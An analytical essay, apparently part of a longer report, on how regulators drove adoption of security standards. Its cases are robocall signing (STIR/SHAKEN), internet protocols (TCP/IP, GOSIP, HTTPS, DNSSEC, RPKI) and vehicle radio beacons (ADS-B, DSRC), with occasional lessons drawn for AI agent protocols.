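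Two groups of businesses told the FCC that fraudsters deliberately route calls over older links to strip out the signatures. Some carriers may just be choosing the cheapest route, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade groups for competing and regional carriers, urged the FCC to set a framework for IP connections between carriers. This would help their members, but it would also address the cases where no fraud is intended better than punishing carriers that have no IP link available.

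### Robocalls with valid signatures

Signing every call would not solve the problem alone, because many illegal calls are already signed. Carriers and the government investigate suspicious calls through *traceback*, in which each carrier names the one that passed it the call. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, said that 48% of illegal calls had an A-level attestation.

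Some A-level attestations are false. In 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached voters with a spoofed number. Lingo Telecom had given 3,978 of the calls an A because its customer had certified that it was entitled to use the numbers. The signatures were cryptographically valid even though the attestations were false. The American Bankers Association found that more than half of the 12,900 calls it examined, which spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, had an A or a B. A B on such a call would not be false, because it doesn't vouch for the caller's right to use the number.

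Carriers have reasons to give A's freely. They earn money from traffic, and the industry standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number. Even an honest carrier may not know whether a caller has that right. A company may get its numbers from one carrier and place calls through another, or buy service from a reseller that the originating carrier knows only as a customer. One possible solution is a *delegate certificate*, which the carrier that assigned the number gives the customer as proof of the right to use it. The same difficulty will arise with agents whenever one company hosts an agent, another resells it and a third gives it instructions. NIST's proposal to tie each agent's identifier to whoever operates it would need a way to pass proof along that chain.

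Other A-level attestations are accurate but still don't help the person answering, because the number belongs to a fraudster. Better number checks cannot fix this, though checking who the customers are might.

The grades are somewhat informative. In TransNexus's August data, 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of calls with a C. But there were about four times as many A calls as C calls, so roughly two-fifths of the signed robocalls had an A. A carrier that accepted every A call would let those robocalls through, and one that blocked every C call would block mostly legitimate calls. The grade is useful as one input among several, which is how carriers generally use it.

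A signature also records who vouched for a call, even a fraudulent one. Lingo could not plausibly deny its part and agreed to pay $1 million. For agents, this accountability may prove more useful than trying to certify good behaviour in advance.

### Robocalls before and after

YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app, estimates that Americans received about 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 46 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centres, and 50.5 billion in 2021, the year of the main deadline. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 4.1 Billion Robocalls in September 2025* (2025) put the total for the first nine months of 2025 at 40.8 billion, about 5% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 54 billion, more than in 2021.

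These estimates include legal calls such as appointment reminders, so they could hide a fall in fraud. Complaints to the FCC suggest some improvement. They fell 38%, from about 193,000 in 2019 to 119,000 in 2022, though they rose from 157,000 to 164,000 between 2020 and 2021 (FCC 2023). But people may also complain less because they have stopped answering unknown numbers, and the FCC introduced several other measures against robocalls in the same years.

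The FCC's first review, in 2022, judged STIR/SHAKEN by how well it authenticated caller ID and found it effective. That is a fair test of the technology, but probably a much easier one than Congress and the public had in mind. In May 2026, FCC Commissioner Olivia Trusty described inconsistent adherence and uneven results after about five years (*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026). The available numbers give no good reason to think that signing calls alone has greatly reduced robocalls.

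### Refusing calls from unlisted carriers

The FCC cannot monitor every call, and fines do little to deter a company that can close and reopen under another name. It therefore relies on other carriers to enforce its rules. Every provider must file an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, certifying how far it has installed STIR/SHAKEN and describing what it does to prevent illegal calls. Other providers may accept calls only from companies with an entry. If the FCC removes a company from the database, other providers must refuse its traffic, and the company can no longer reach American phones.

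This gives the FCC a manageable number of companies to supervise. The database had 10,872 providers in April 2026, while the country had 471 million retail phone connections. The rule also applies to foreign carriers that use American numbers, because the US company receiving their calls has to check that they are in the database.

The process can still be slow. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) describes a small provider that the FCC notified about suspected illegal traffic in September 2025. The provider continued to transmit suspected illegal calls after the notice. The FCC issued an initial finding in February 2026 and a removal order in March, six months after the notice. The FCC has also removed providers in bulk for paperwork failures, with more than 1,200 removed in August 2025.

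Getting into the Robocall Mitigation Database has been too easy. Providers write their own entries, so a listing shows only that a company has filed one. A rule published in January 2026 requires providers to recertify every year and pay a $100 fee, and sets a base penalty of $10,000 for false information (Orrick, *FCC finalizes rule strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database filing requirements*, 2026). In July the FCC (2026) proposed stricter filing requirements.

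The power to revoke signing tokens has been weaker still. The Governance Authority told the FCC that the only tokens it had permanently revoked on its own initiative belonged to carriers that failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. It had revoked others after FCC enforcement, and it let some carriers accused of improper signing correct the problem and return. Yet the worst offenders seem easy to find, since 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in ZipDX's analysis.

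The FCC's May 2026 proposal would make carriers investigate the companies whose calls they accept. Carriers would collect evidence of a real business address, the names of anyone owning 10% or more and details of any recent regulatory actions, and would keep monitoring the traffic. The Governance Authority would apply similar checks before issuing tokens. The FCC has moved to restrict access to numbers as well as to the network. Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* that it voted on 19 November to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from getting American numbers directly.

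Stricter exclusion can hurt legitimate callers. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its carrier intended to give its users' calls a C-level attestation, and that it had no commercially feasible way to fix this. Receiving carriers might then block those calls or label them as spam. Any rule that lets companies refuse traffic needs a quick appeals process for the people whose traffic they refuse.

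For agent protocols, the equivalent would be a rule that large clients connect only to servers listed in an official registry. The rule could work without inspecting every server, but registration would have to require more than filling in a form. Phone regulators also have an advantage over agent regulators, because a carrier needs numbers and connections from other companies before it can operate, while a developer can put an MCP server on the internet without anyone's permission.

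## Internet protocols: a failed replacement and slow additions

The US Defense Department replaced the basic protocol of ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, with TCP/IP in little more than a year. It could do so because it paid for the network and controlled the switches that carried its traffic. Nobody could join ARPANET without approval, whereas anyone can put a server on today's internet. The government later tried to replace TCP/IP using only its power as a customer, and failed. Most changes since then have been additions. The security additions have taken more than a decade to reach half of their potential users, and one is still below 10%.

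### Cutting off the last ARPANET hosts

ARPANET's original protocol, the Network Control Program (NCP), was designed for computers on a single network. Unlike TCP/IP, it could not carry traffic to the radio and satellite networks that the Defense Department was building. Haughney (1980) warned users in *ARPANET Newsletter* that TCP/IP would replace NCP over the next three years. *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) set a deadline of 1 January 1983, about 14 months later. Each organisation had to convert its own computers.

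Few computers had to convert. *Summary of Smallberg Surveys* (Westine, Smallberg and Postel, 1983) puts the whole internet at 315 hosts, or attached computers, in early December 1982. About 200 of the 328 addresses on a January 1983 list were on ARPANET, according to BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority*.

A host with only NCP could not communicate with one with only TCP/IP, so the plan included relay hosts that ran both. Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts. An even split of 200 hosts would have given 10,000 (100 × 100), but he expected many hosts to run both protocols for a while, which would keep the peak at 3,825 (85 × 45). Although he called these numbers speculative, they show why replacing a protocol is much easier when many hosts run both the old and the new one for a time.

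The network's managers rehearsed the cut-off for four hours in October 1982 and for three full days in November and December. During the rehearsals, the switches rejected every NCP message and replied that the communication was administratively prohibited. A notice in the newsletter that Haughney had started warned that "the end of the world is near" for anyone who had not implemented TCP/IP.

In *Question*, Malis (2020) recalls spending New Year's Day turning off NCP for one unapproved host after another and taking calls from unhappy site managers. An organisation that needed more time had to justify its request and supply a conversion schedule. By 13 January the network's managers had exempted 44 addresses, including one at the information centre that sent out the newsletter. Of the 44 exemptions, 25 lasted only until 1 February.

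The cut-off seems to have persuaded people to convert when warnings had not. The number of hosts accepting remote logins over TCP rose from 95 on 28 December to 151 a week later. Some computers were probably off over Christmas, but no weekly count in December had exceeded 103. McKenzie (2020), in *Question*, says the conversion ended in June 1983.

The changeover was also a missed opportunity to add security. Every ARPANET host had to install new software, but TCP/IP had no way to check that a message came from the address it gave. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, the network's early users were mostly academics who trusted one another. In November 1988 a self-copying program by a graduate student, Robert Morris, disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. A security requirement in 1982 would have applied to only a few hundred machines, although cryptography would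 have been slow on the computers of the time.

### A purchasing rule against TCP/IP

By the late 1980s, the US government wanted to move to another set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). International standards bodies had designed OSI, and the European Community and manufacturers such as IBM supported it. Officials hoped common protocols would let agencies connect equipment from different manufacturers and choose from more suppliers.

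From 15 August 1990, the rule, called GOSIP (formally FIPS 146), required agencies to specify OSI protocols when they bought networking products with the same functions as those protocols. *GOSIP Overview* describes the rule as binding on new purchases and major upgrades, so agencies could keep the systems they had.

NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) shows how little the rule constrained agencies. The head of an agency could waive it if compliance would harm the agency's mission, or would impose a large cost that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. Agencies could also buy other protocols alongside OSI "for the indefinite future", and nobody planned to switch TCP/IP off. An agency could therefore buy OSI software to satisfy the rule, buy TCP/IP as well, and use only TCP/IP.

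Many people still expected the rule to work. Datapro (1991), an industry report, predicted that OSI would eventually replace the older TCP/IP despite its huge installed base. FOPG (1990), a federal planning group, was more sceptical in a draft from the month before the rule took effect. OSI still lacked a way to route traffic between separately run networks, a directory for looking up names, and management tools. The group concluded that these gaps and TCP/IP's existing users would prevent OSI from taking over.

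Federal agencies were big customers, but they needed to communicate with universities, contractors and foreign researchers, whose choices the rule did not control. The NIST CSL Bulletin *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992) put worldwide spending in 1991 at $1.2 billion on TCP/IP products and $550 million on OSI. TCP/IP also came free with popular versions of the Unix operating system. The government was supporting both TCP/IP and OSI, because the National Science Foundation was paying for a TCP/IP network that linked universities across the country.

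OSI's committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone had built working products, and compromises between national delegations made the results complicated. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintained TCP/IP, expected working software first. Bucknall and colleagues note that by the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP.

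NIST appointed a panel to review the policy in September 1993. One member, Milo Medin of NASA, told the IETF in March 1994 that, in his personal view, the battle had ended long before and convergence would come from "market forces, not Government fiat" (NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*). The panel's final report, announced in the Federal Register (1994), advised agencies to choose protocols based on their existing systems, costs and the products on the market. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement to specify OSI, less than five years after it took effect.

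The revised standard kept nearly the same objectives as the old one, including connecting equipment from different manufacturers and widening the choice of suppliers. TCP/IP was already achieving both. If the original rule had required these results without specifying a protocol, agencies could have met it with TCP/IP from the start. One part of the OSI effort, the X.509 format for digital certificates, survived, and secure websites use it today.

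### HTTPS and its first two decades

The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages without encryption, so whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi could read a customer's messages or change the page she sees. HTTPS prevents this in most cases. The website identifies itself with a certificate, much as a phone carrier does when it signs a call. The browser and site then agree on temporary keys and use them to encrypt everything that follows.

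The IETF published the HTTPS specification in 2000, but for years sites used it mainly for payments, because the card industry required it there. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS. Certificates cost money and were hard to install. A site without one suffered little direct harm, since eavesdropping mostly hurt its visitors.

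Bucknall and colleagues credit three developments with finally making HTTPS widespread.

- Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015, with software that installed and renewed them automatically.
- Browsers began to warn users. From January 2017, Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 it labelled all unencrypted pages.
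- The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum, M-15-13, in June 2015. It required federal agencies to make their public websites available only over HTTPS by the end of 2016.

They do not estimate how much each contributed. Mozilla's Firefox data give some idea of the timing. The share of page loads that used HTTPS rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to just under 50% at the end of 2016, about two-thirds at the end of 2017 and 77% at the end of 2018.

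The federal rule probably had the smallest direct effect. It covered a little over a thousand federal domains, while the web had well over a hundred million active sites. Some agencies were slow to comply, and in October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security had to order them to finish. The rule may have set an example or pushed hosting companies to improve their products, but its effect on private sites would be hard to detect in these figures.

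Let's Encrypt clearly mattered to small sites. By January 2019 it had issued certificates for 223 million domain names. That number overstates its effect, since some of those sites would have bought a certificate anyway, and Cloudflare had offered its customers free HTTPS since 2014. A few very large sites, which could always afford certificates, also account for a large share of page loads. When one of them switched to HTTPS, the percentage of page loads using it jumped for reasons that had little to do with price.

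The fastest growth came in 2017, the first year of Chrome's warnings. But 2017 was also Let's Encrypt's second full year, and Google had announced the warnings in September 2016, so some sites would have moved before they began.

Even with better data, it may not be possible to divide the credit between free certificates and browser warnings. Suppose adopting HTTPS takes a small site's owner 100 units of money and effort and is worth 2 units to her. A free, automatic certificate cuts the 100 to 5, which is still more than 2. A browser warning raises the value to 20, since visitors might leave, but that is still less than 100. She adopts HTTPS only if both changes happen. The evidence suggests that the two together caused most of the shift to HTTPS, and that warnings without cheap certificates would have penalized many small sites that could not easily comply.

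HTTPS also had the advantage that browsers had supported it since the 1990s, so a site that switched protected its visitors immediately, whatever other sites did. Sites could keep old HTTP links working by redirecting them, but an attacker could intercept the first unencrypted request. M-15-13 therefore also required agencies to tell browsers to refuse HTTP on later visits.

### Additions that depend on other people

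IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI offer much less to early adopters. The adoption figures below measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Protocol | Specified | Adoption | What an early adopter needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | 95% to 99% of page visits in Chrome (2025) | Browsers that support it, which already existed |
| IPv6 | 1998 | About 50% of internet users (2026) | Sites and networks that also use IPv6 |
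| RPKI | 2012 | About 50% of routes covered (2026) | Networks that reject routes which fail the check |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Under 10% of domain names (2026) | Internet providers that check signatures |

IPv6 is a replacement for IPv4, although networks can run both at once. It exists because IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses. A computer with only an IPv6 address cannot directly reach one with only an IPv4 address, so early adopters had to keep IPv4 running and pay for a second system that gave access to almost nothing new. Meanwhile, equipment that let a whole household or office share one IPv4 address eased the shortage.

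The US government has three times told its agencies to adopt IPv6. In 2005 OMB required their main networks to be able to carry it by June 2008. Agencies had to demonstrate this capability but did not have to keep using IPv6. GOSIP had the same weakness. In 2010 OMB told agencies to use IPv6 on public websites by September 2012, and many missed that date. A 2020 memorandum set a target for 80% of the devices on federal networks to use only IPv6 by the end of September 2025.

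These orders may have encouraged manufacturers to support IPv6, but they did not persuade other organisations to turn it on. Mobile phone companies had a stronger reason to do so, because they were adding millions of customers and IPv4 addresses had become scarce and expensive. A large carrier could give its customers IPv6 addresses and translate their traffic whenever a website had only IPv4. Apple helped from 2016 by requiring developers to make their iPhone apps work on IPv6-only networks if they wanted to stay in its App Store.

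DNSSEC protects the Domain Name System, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. An attacker who forges the directory's answer can send a bank's customers to the wrong computer. DNSSEC adds a signature to each answer, but the signature helps only if the customer's internet provider, or another service that looks up the name, checks it. Name owners and providers therefore wait for each other to adopt it, as phone companies did with signed calls.

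Going first is also risky. If the bank lets a signature expire, customers whose providers check signatures can no longer reach it, though other customers can. A bank that uses HTTPS already has some protection, because the wrong computer normally cannot present the bank's certificate.

OMB ordered agencies to sign their .gov names with DNSSEC by December 2009, but a survey soon afterwards found that about 80% had missed the deadline. The organisations that run the Dutch and Swedish domains instead offered small discounts to the companies that sell and manage names, which could sign thousands at once. More than half of Dutch names are now signed. Low global adoption therefore reflects incentives more than DNSSEC's ability to work at scale.

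RPKI deals with routes between networks. Each network announces which blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbours traditionally accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement spread, and much of the world could not reach YouTube for about two hours. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record.

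An RPKI record protects its owner only where other networks check it. But a few very large carriers connect most of the others, so each carrier that starts checking protects many networks. AT&T began in 2019 and other large carriers followed, which gave smaller networks a better reason to publish records. The protection is still partial because RPKI checks only the network listed as a route's endpoint, so an attacker can falsely claim to be one step away from the rightful network.

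### Does retrofitting become more expensive?

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that a protocol which neglects security early builds up a deficit that becomes harder to fix as adoption grows. Their history shows convincingly that security additions are slow even when the technology works, but not that they become harder, because they do not compare the difficulty of the same addition at two different times. IPv6 is also an odd example of a security deficit, since its main purpose was to provide more addresses.

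The claim looks right for replacements. The Defense Department could exempt ARPANET hosts one at a time, and its engineers could take calls from the people they had cut off. Nobody could run a changeover that way for the billions of devices that use IPv4.

HTTPS fits the claim less well. It spread fastest when the web was larger than it had ever been, because automation had reduced the work for each site. Suppose securing a site costs $500 when there are a million sites, and $2 when there are 200 million. The total falls from $500 million to $400 million even though the web has grown 200-fold. Growth also helped by creating hosting companies and browser makers big enough to make changes for millions of sites or users at once. The harm during the delay does grow with adoption, since more people send private information without protection each year.

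Wide adoption can also make a protocol harder to change. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) calls this ossification and gives the example of TLS, the encryption layer in HTTPS. When the IETF was preparing TLS 1.3, tests showed that some security equipment already in use broke connections that announced the new version. The designers could still improve the protocol, but they had to make TLS 1.3's opening messages look like those of TLS 1.2.

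The number of users who must switch together may matter more than the total number of users. SSH, a program that encrypts remote logins, appeared in 1995 and largely displaced the unencrypted Telnet within several years. An organisation usually controlled both the computers its staff used and the ones they logged in to, so it could switch both and benefit at once. DNSSEC is still rare after ten more years than SSH took, because the two sides that must adopt it usually belong to different organisations.

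Acting early also has risks. If a government had required web encryption in 1995, it would probably have chosen SSL 2.0, an early protocol with serious flaws. US export rules at the time also limited software sold abroad to weak encryption. Many servers kept supporting those weak methods long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force some connections to use them. An early mandate that required a specific encryption method could have left even more of that old encryption in place.

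Bucknall and colleagues advise treating the internet's difficulties as a lower bound for what agent protocols could face. That seems too strong, because the web had to wait for free certificates and automatic renewal, while agent developers can use both from the start. The comparison is more worrying for safeguards like DNSSEC, which do little until separate organisations adopt them, than for those like HTTPS, which one side already supports.

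## Radio safety beacons: a mandate that held for aircraft and one that failed for cars

American regulators have twice tried to make vehicles broadcast their position by radio to help prevent collisions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required this for aircraft in 2010, and about 100,000 private aircraft had the equipment by the 2020 deadline. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a similar requirement for cars in 2017 but abandoned it in 2023.

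Both standards depend heavily on network effects. A car that broadcasts its position protects nobody until other cars can receive the message, whereas a website can usefully adopt HTTPS even if no other site does.

### How aircraft report their position

Controllers traditionally located aircraft by radar. With Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), the aircraft reports its own position.

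1. A receiver on board, normally GPS, works out where the aircraft is.
2. A transmitter broadcasts the aircraft's identity, position, altitude and speed, about once a second.
3. Ground stations pick up the message and pass it to controllers.
4. Other aircraft can pick it up too, if they carry a receiver, and show it to their pilots.

ADS-B has a transmitting half, ADS-B Out, and a receiving half, ADS-B In. The FAA's rule, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance--Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements To Support Air Traffic Control* (2010), required only the transmitting half.

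The ground stations removed much of the early adopter's problem. The FAA planned to finish building them in 2013, seven years before the deadline, so a broadcast would be useful to controllers even if no other aircraft could receive it. A pilot who bought ADS-B In could also see aircraft that had no ADS-B, because the stations rebroadcast those aircraft's radar positions.

The FAA allowed two incompatible radio links. Aircraft flying at 18,000 feet or higher had to use 1090 MHz, the internationally agreed frequency. Lower-flying aircraft could use 978 MHz instead, which also carried free weather reports. Ground stations repeated each group's messages on the other frequency so that both groups could see all the traffic. This let the FAA accommodate private pilots without splitting the network, but it had to pay for the rebroadcasting.

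### Ten years' notice

Aircraft owners had until 1 January 2020 to fit the transmitter. Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted an earlier date, while some airlines and equipment firms wanted a later or more flexible one. The FAA kept 2020 because that date let most airlines install the equipment during scheduled maintenance. It later let airlines keep some older GPS receivers until the end of 2024 if they had fitted the transmitter by the 2020 deadline.

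The economic case for the rule was weak. The FAA expected it to cost $3.3 billion to $7.0 billion. At a 7% annual discount rate, it estimated a net result between a gain of $0.6 billion and a loss of $2.0 billion. The GAO noted that the benefits the FAA counted were mainly savings in fuel, time and carbon dioxide emissions. These went largely to airlines and their passengers. In its original proposal, the FAA estimated that equipping private and business aircraft would cost $1.2 billion to $4.5 billion. It later estimated their owners' benefits at no more than $200 million.

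Waiting made sense for these owners. About 7,500 American aircraft already broadcast some ADS-B data in 2010, but only about 1,500 sent enough to be useful to controllers, and all of the older equipment would need an upgrade to satisfy the new rule. The FAA considered several ways to use the older equipment in the meantime, one of which would have brought $72 million in benefits for $31 million in costs. But the agency decided against encouraging people to buy equipment they would have to upgrade again by 2020.

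By 2016 the cheapest transmitters cost about $2,000 before installation, and that year the FAA began offering a $500 rebate to owners of single-engine piston aircraft. It had enough money for 20,000 rebates, but owners claimed only about half of them in the first year, so the FAA reopened the offer in 2018. Roughly 20,000 private aircraft had ADS-B Out in mid-2016, compared with about 100,000 at the start of 2020, so most owners acted in the last third of the ten years. Far more of them probably acted because of the approaching deadline than because of the rebate, though falling prices helped.

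The FAA could enforce the deadline because it controls access to the airspace. An aircraft needs ADS-B Out to fly near the busiest airports, anywhere at or above 18,000 feet, and in most airspace above 10,000 feet, but not to fly low over farmland. An owner without the equipment can ask for an exception, which controllers may refuse. Compliance is also easy to check, since ground stations can detect whether an aircraft's transmitter is working properly. The FAA did not need to find unequipped aircraft that stayed on the ground, because they posed no risk of a midair collision.

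### Leaving out the receiver

Many commenters, including the NTSB and the pilots' union, told the FAA that most of the benefits would come from ADS-B In. The agency replied that the standards for using it between aircraft were too immature, and that it planned to settle on a strategy by 2012. Waiting was reasonable, but the agency set no deadline for a second rule, and by 2026 it still had not required ADS-B In.

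On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another* (2026) reports that the helicopter's ADS-B Out transmitter was switched off for security reasons, although it was only on a training flight, and that the transmitter did not work anyway. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, has said that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision. This is plausible even with the helicopter's transmitter off, because its crew could have received the jet's broadcast directly, and the jet's crew could have received the helicopter's radar position from the ground.

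Senators said the NTSB had recommended such technology 18 times, according to AIN (2026). Even after the collision, Congress took almost two years to agree on a mandate. In February 2026, the House voted 264 to 133 for a Senate bill, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure (DLA Piper, 2026). The House then passed its own version by 396 to 10, which let private pilots use portable receivers and would spare them most of the installation cost, according to AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026). The pilots' union wanted receivers built into flight decks, with audible alerts, according to Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026).

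On 7 December 2026, negotiators from both chambers announced a compromise on the ROTOR Act that covers civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace, except on high-security missions. The deadline for ADS-B In receivers is 2031, according to *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026). If Congress passes the bill, pilots will have to carry receivers 11 years after they had to carry transmitters.

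### A radio band reserved for cars

In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 megahertz of radio spectrum, from 5.850 to 5.925 GHz, for vehicles to communicate with each other and with roadside equipment. In 2003 it adopted Dedicated Short-Range Communications (DSRC), a technology related to Wi-Fi, as the standard for the band, but it did not require any car to have DSRC.

A car with a DSRC radio broadcasts its position, speed, heading and brake status about ten times a second. A car approaching a junction can then warn its driver about another car hidden behind a building, where a camera or radar cannot detect it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) puts the radio's range at 300 metres or more, nearly twice that of some sensors then available.

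NHTSA began a rulemaking in August 2014, 15 years after the FCC reserved the spectrum. The draft rule then spent 331 days under review at the White House, according to the American Action Forum's *Regulation Review*. NHTSA published it on 12 January 2017, eight days before a new president took office.

The proposal would have required DSRC in all new cars and light trucks. Chemical Facility Security News (2017) describes a three-year phase-in that would have started two years after the final rule. NHTSA estimated the cost at roughly $135 to $300 per vehicle, or $2.2 billion to $5 billion a year. It expected two possible warning systems, one for junctions and one for left turns, to prevent hundreds of thousands of crashes and more than 1,000 deaths a year. But those benefits would have taken decades to arrive in full. The American Action Forum cites an estimate of 1,321 lives saved in 2051.

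The delay comes from both the network effect and the slow replacement of old cars. Two cars can warn each other only if both have the radio. If a share *p* of cars has it and cars meet at random, both cars have it in *p*² of encounters. Suppose every new car has a radio and new cars replace a random 6% of the fleet each year.

| Years after the rule takes effect | Cars with the radio | Encounters in which both cars have it |
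|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 20 | 71% | 50% |
| 30 | 84% | 71% |

After five years, more than a quarter of drivers would have paid for a system that worked in one out of 14 encounters. NHTSA argued that the market would not adopt the system without a mandate because each buyer's benefit depended on what other buyers chose. The aircraft rule avoided this slow adoption by requiring owners to retrofit existing aircraft by a single date.

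### How DSRC lost its spectrum

A rival to DSRC, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), appeared while NHTSA's proposal was pending. It uses mobile phone technology but lets cars exchange messages without going through a phone mast. The industry finished the first C-V2X specification in 2017. C-V2X and DSRC radios cannot decode each other's signals, even if both send the same information. NHTSA's proposal allowed other technologies only if they could communicate with DSRC, so a C-V2X car would in practice have needed both radios.

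Carmakers disagreed about whether to use DSRC or C-V2X. General Motors put DSRC in one Cadillac model in 2017. Toyota announced in 2018 that it would start fitting DSRC in 2021, but suspended the plan a year later, citing a lack of commitment from industry and government. Ford chose C-V2X. Meanwhile, NHTSA's proposal made no visible progress.

Cable and technology companies had been asking for years to use the band for Wi-Fi. In November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses and kept 30 for vehicles, which would have to use C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) gives as one reason that the expected DSRC services "had not come to fruition in the 20 years" since the agency reserved the spectrum. The Transportation Department objected to the change. A federal appeals court upheld the change in 2022, and NHTSA withdrew its proposal in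 November 2023.

The FCC adopted final rules for C-V2X in November 2024. Until then, anyone deploying it needed a temporary waiver, according to ITS America's *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024). The new rules let existing DSRC licences run no later than 14 December 2026. The FCC thought two years was enough for the remaining DSRC users to switch or shut down. That is shorter than the ten years aircraft owners had, but few DSRC users were left. C-V2X is now the only technology permitted for this purpose in the United States. For the second time, the government has chosen a standard before the market has, without requiring carmakers to install it.

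### Competing explanations for the failure in cars

The government's early choice of DSRC probably was not the main reason it failed, though some people blame it. C-V2X did not exist for most of DSRC's life, and carmakers did not install DSRC during those years either. Volkswagen began fitting a closely related Wi-Fi-based radio to its Golf in Europe in 2019, so the technology was usable. The FAA also chose its radio links early, when only about 1,500 aircraft sent useful data, and its mandate held. The early choice of DSRC did some harm after 2017, because carmakers then had a reason to wait and see which standard would win. If that choice was the main problem, carmakers should adopt C-V2X now that the law allows it, but its final rules are too recent to show whether they will.

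A second possibility is that NHTSA acted too late, and that a mandate a few years earlier would have created an installed base that was hard to abandon. If NHTSA had issued a final rule in 2015 with the phase-in it later proposed, half of new vehicles would have needed DSRC in 2017, three-quarters in 2018 and all of them in 2019. Americans were buying about 17 million vehicles a year, so about 38 million would have had DSRC by the end of 2019 (2.25 × 17 million). The FCC could hardly have called the band unused. It could still have cut the band to 30 megahertz, which it considered enough for basic safety messages, but making those cars' radios obsolete would have been far harder.

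NHTSA could not responsibly have acted much earlier than that. The main road trial, with about 2,800 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, began only in 2012. NHTSA therefore had about three or four years between getting good evidence and facing a finished rival, and it spent them on an initial notice, a proposal and a White House review. This fits David's idea of a narrow window, although NHTSA knew fairly well which standard it wanted.

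A third explanation, that car regulators have no control point like the FAA's airspace, is only partly right. Lacking one would lead to widespread noncompliance, but NHTSA never had a rule that anyone could violate. NHTSA also has a control point for new cars, since a few dozen manufacturers must meet its standards before selling them. But it has no practical way to keep unequipped older cars off the road, so the benefits would have come slowly, which made the proposal easier to put off. Critics could argue, for example, that cameras and radar would improve enough in the meantime. NHTSA disagreed, because sensors still cannot detect what is around a corner.

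Competing demand for spectrum best explains the events of 2020, when the vehicle service lost its frequencies to someone with a stronger claim. That demand does not explain why the band had so few users by then. Aircraft transponders were already using 1090 MHz before ADS-B, so nobody could have complained that the frequency had too few users.

The late decision best fits the record, because it explains both why the band was empty and why there were too few equipped cars to justify keeping it. Demand for Wi-Fi then turned the delay into a failure. Divided authority probably made both problems worse. The FAA wrote the aircraft rule, built the ground stations and ran the air traffic control system that used them, whereas NHTSA needed spectrum that another agency could take away. But this compares one success with one failure, and the two differed in several ways, so it cannot show how much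 each difference mattered.

### A mandate for unsigned messages

The car standard that failed had much better security than the aircraft standard that succeeded. NHTSA's proposal would have had cars sign their messages so that others could check that each message came from an authorised device. ADS-B messages have no signature, so anyone with a suitable radio can broadcast a false position for a real aircraft or report one that does not exist. Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon demonstrated this in a laboratory in 2012 with commercially available equipment.

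Commenters, including the Defense Department, had raised security concerns before the FAA issued its rule. The FAA replied that ADS-B was no more vulnerable to spoofing than the existing transponder-based radar, and that encryption would limit international use. Both answers missed part of the problem. Transponder signals are also unsigned, but radar measures an aircraft's direction and distance independently, while ADS-B relies on the position in the message. Messages can also be signed without being encrypted, so anyone could still have read them, although countries would have needed to agree on who issued the credentials.

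The FAA's more convincing answer was that controllers would not rely on ADS-B alone. Their system combines ADS-B with radar and can reveal a false aircraft that radar does not detect. The FAA therefore planned to keep all 150 of its long-range transponder radars and about 40 at busy airports, partly as a backup for GPS failures. Keeping the radars protects controllers, but the government must keep paying for much of the older system.

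Adding signatures now would be difficult. A 1090 MHz message has room for 56 bits of data, and a common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, so one signature would need ten messages. Aircraft could reduce the load by signing only some of their broadcasts, but the frequency is already crowded and every receiver would still need new software. An MCP message isn't limited to so few bits, so signing it would be much easier technically.

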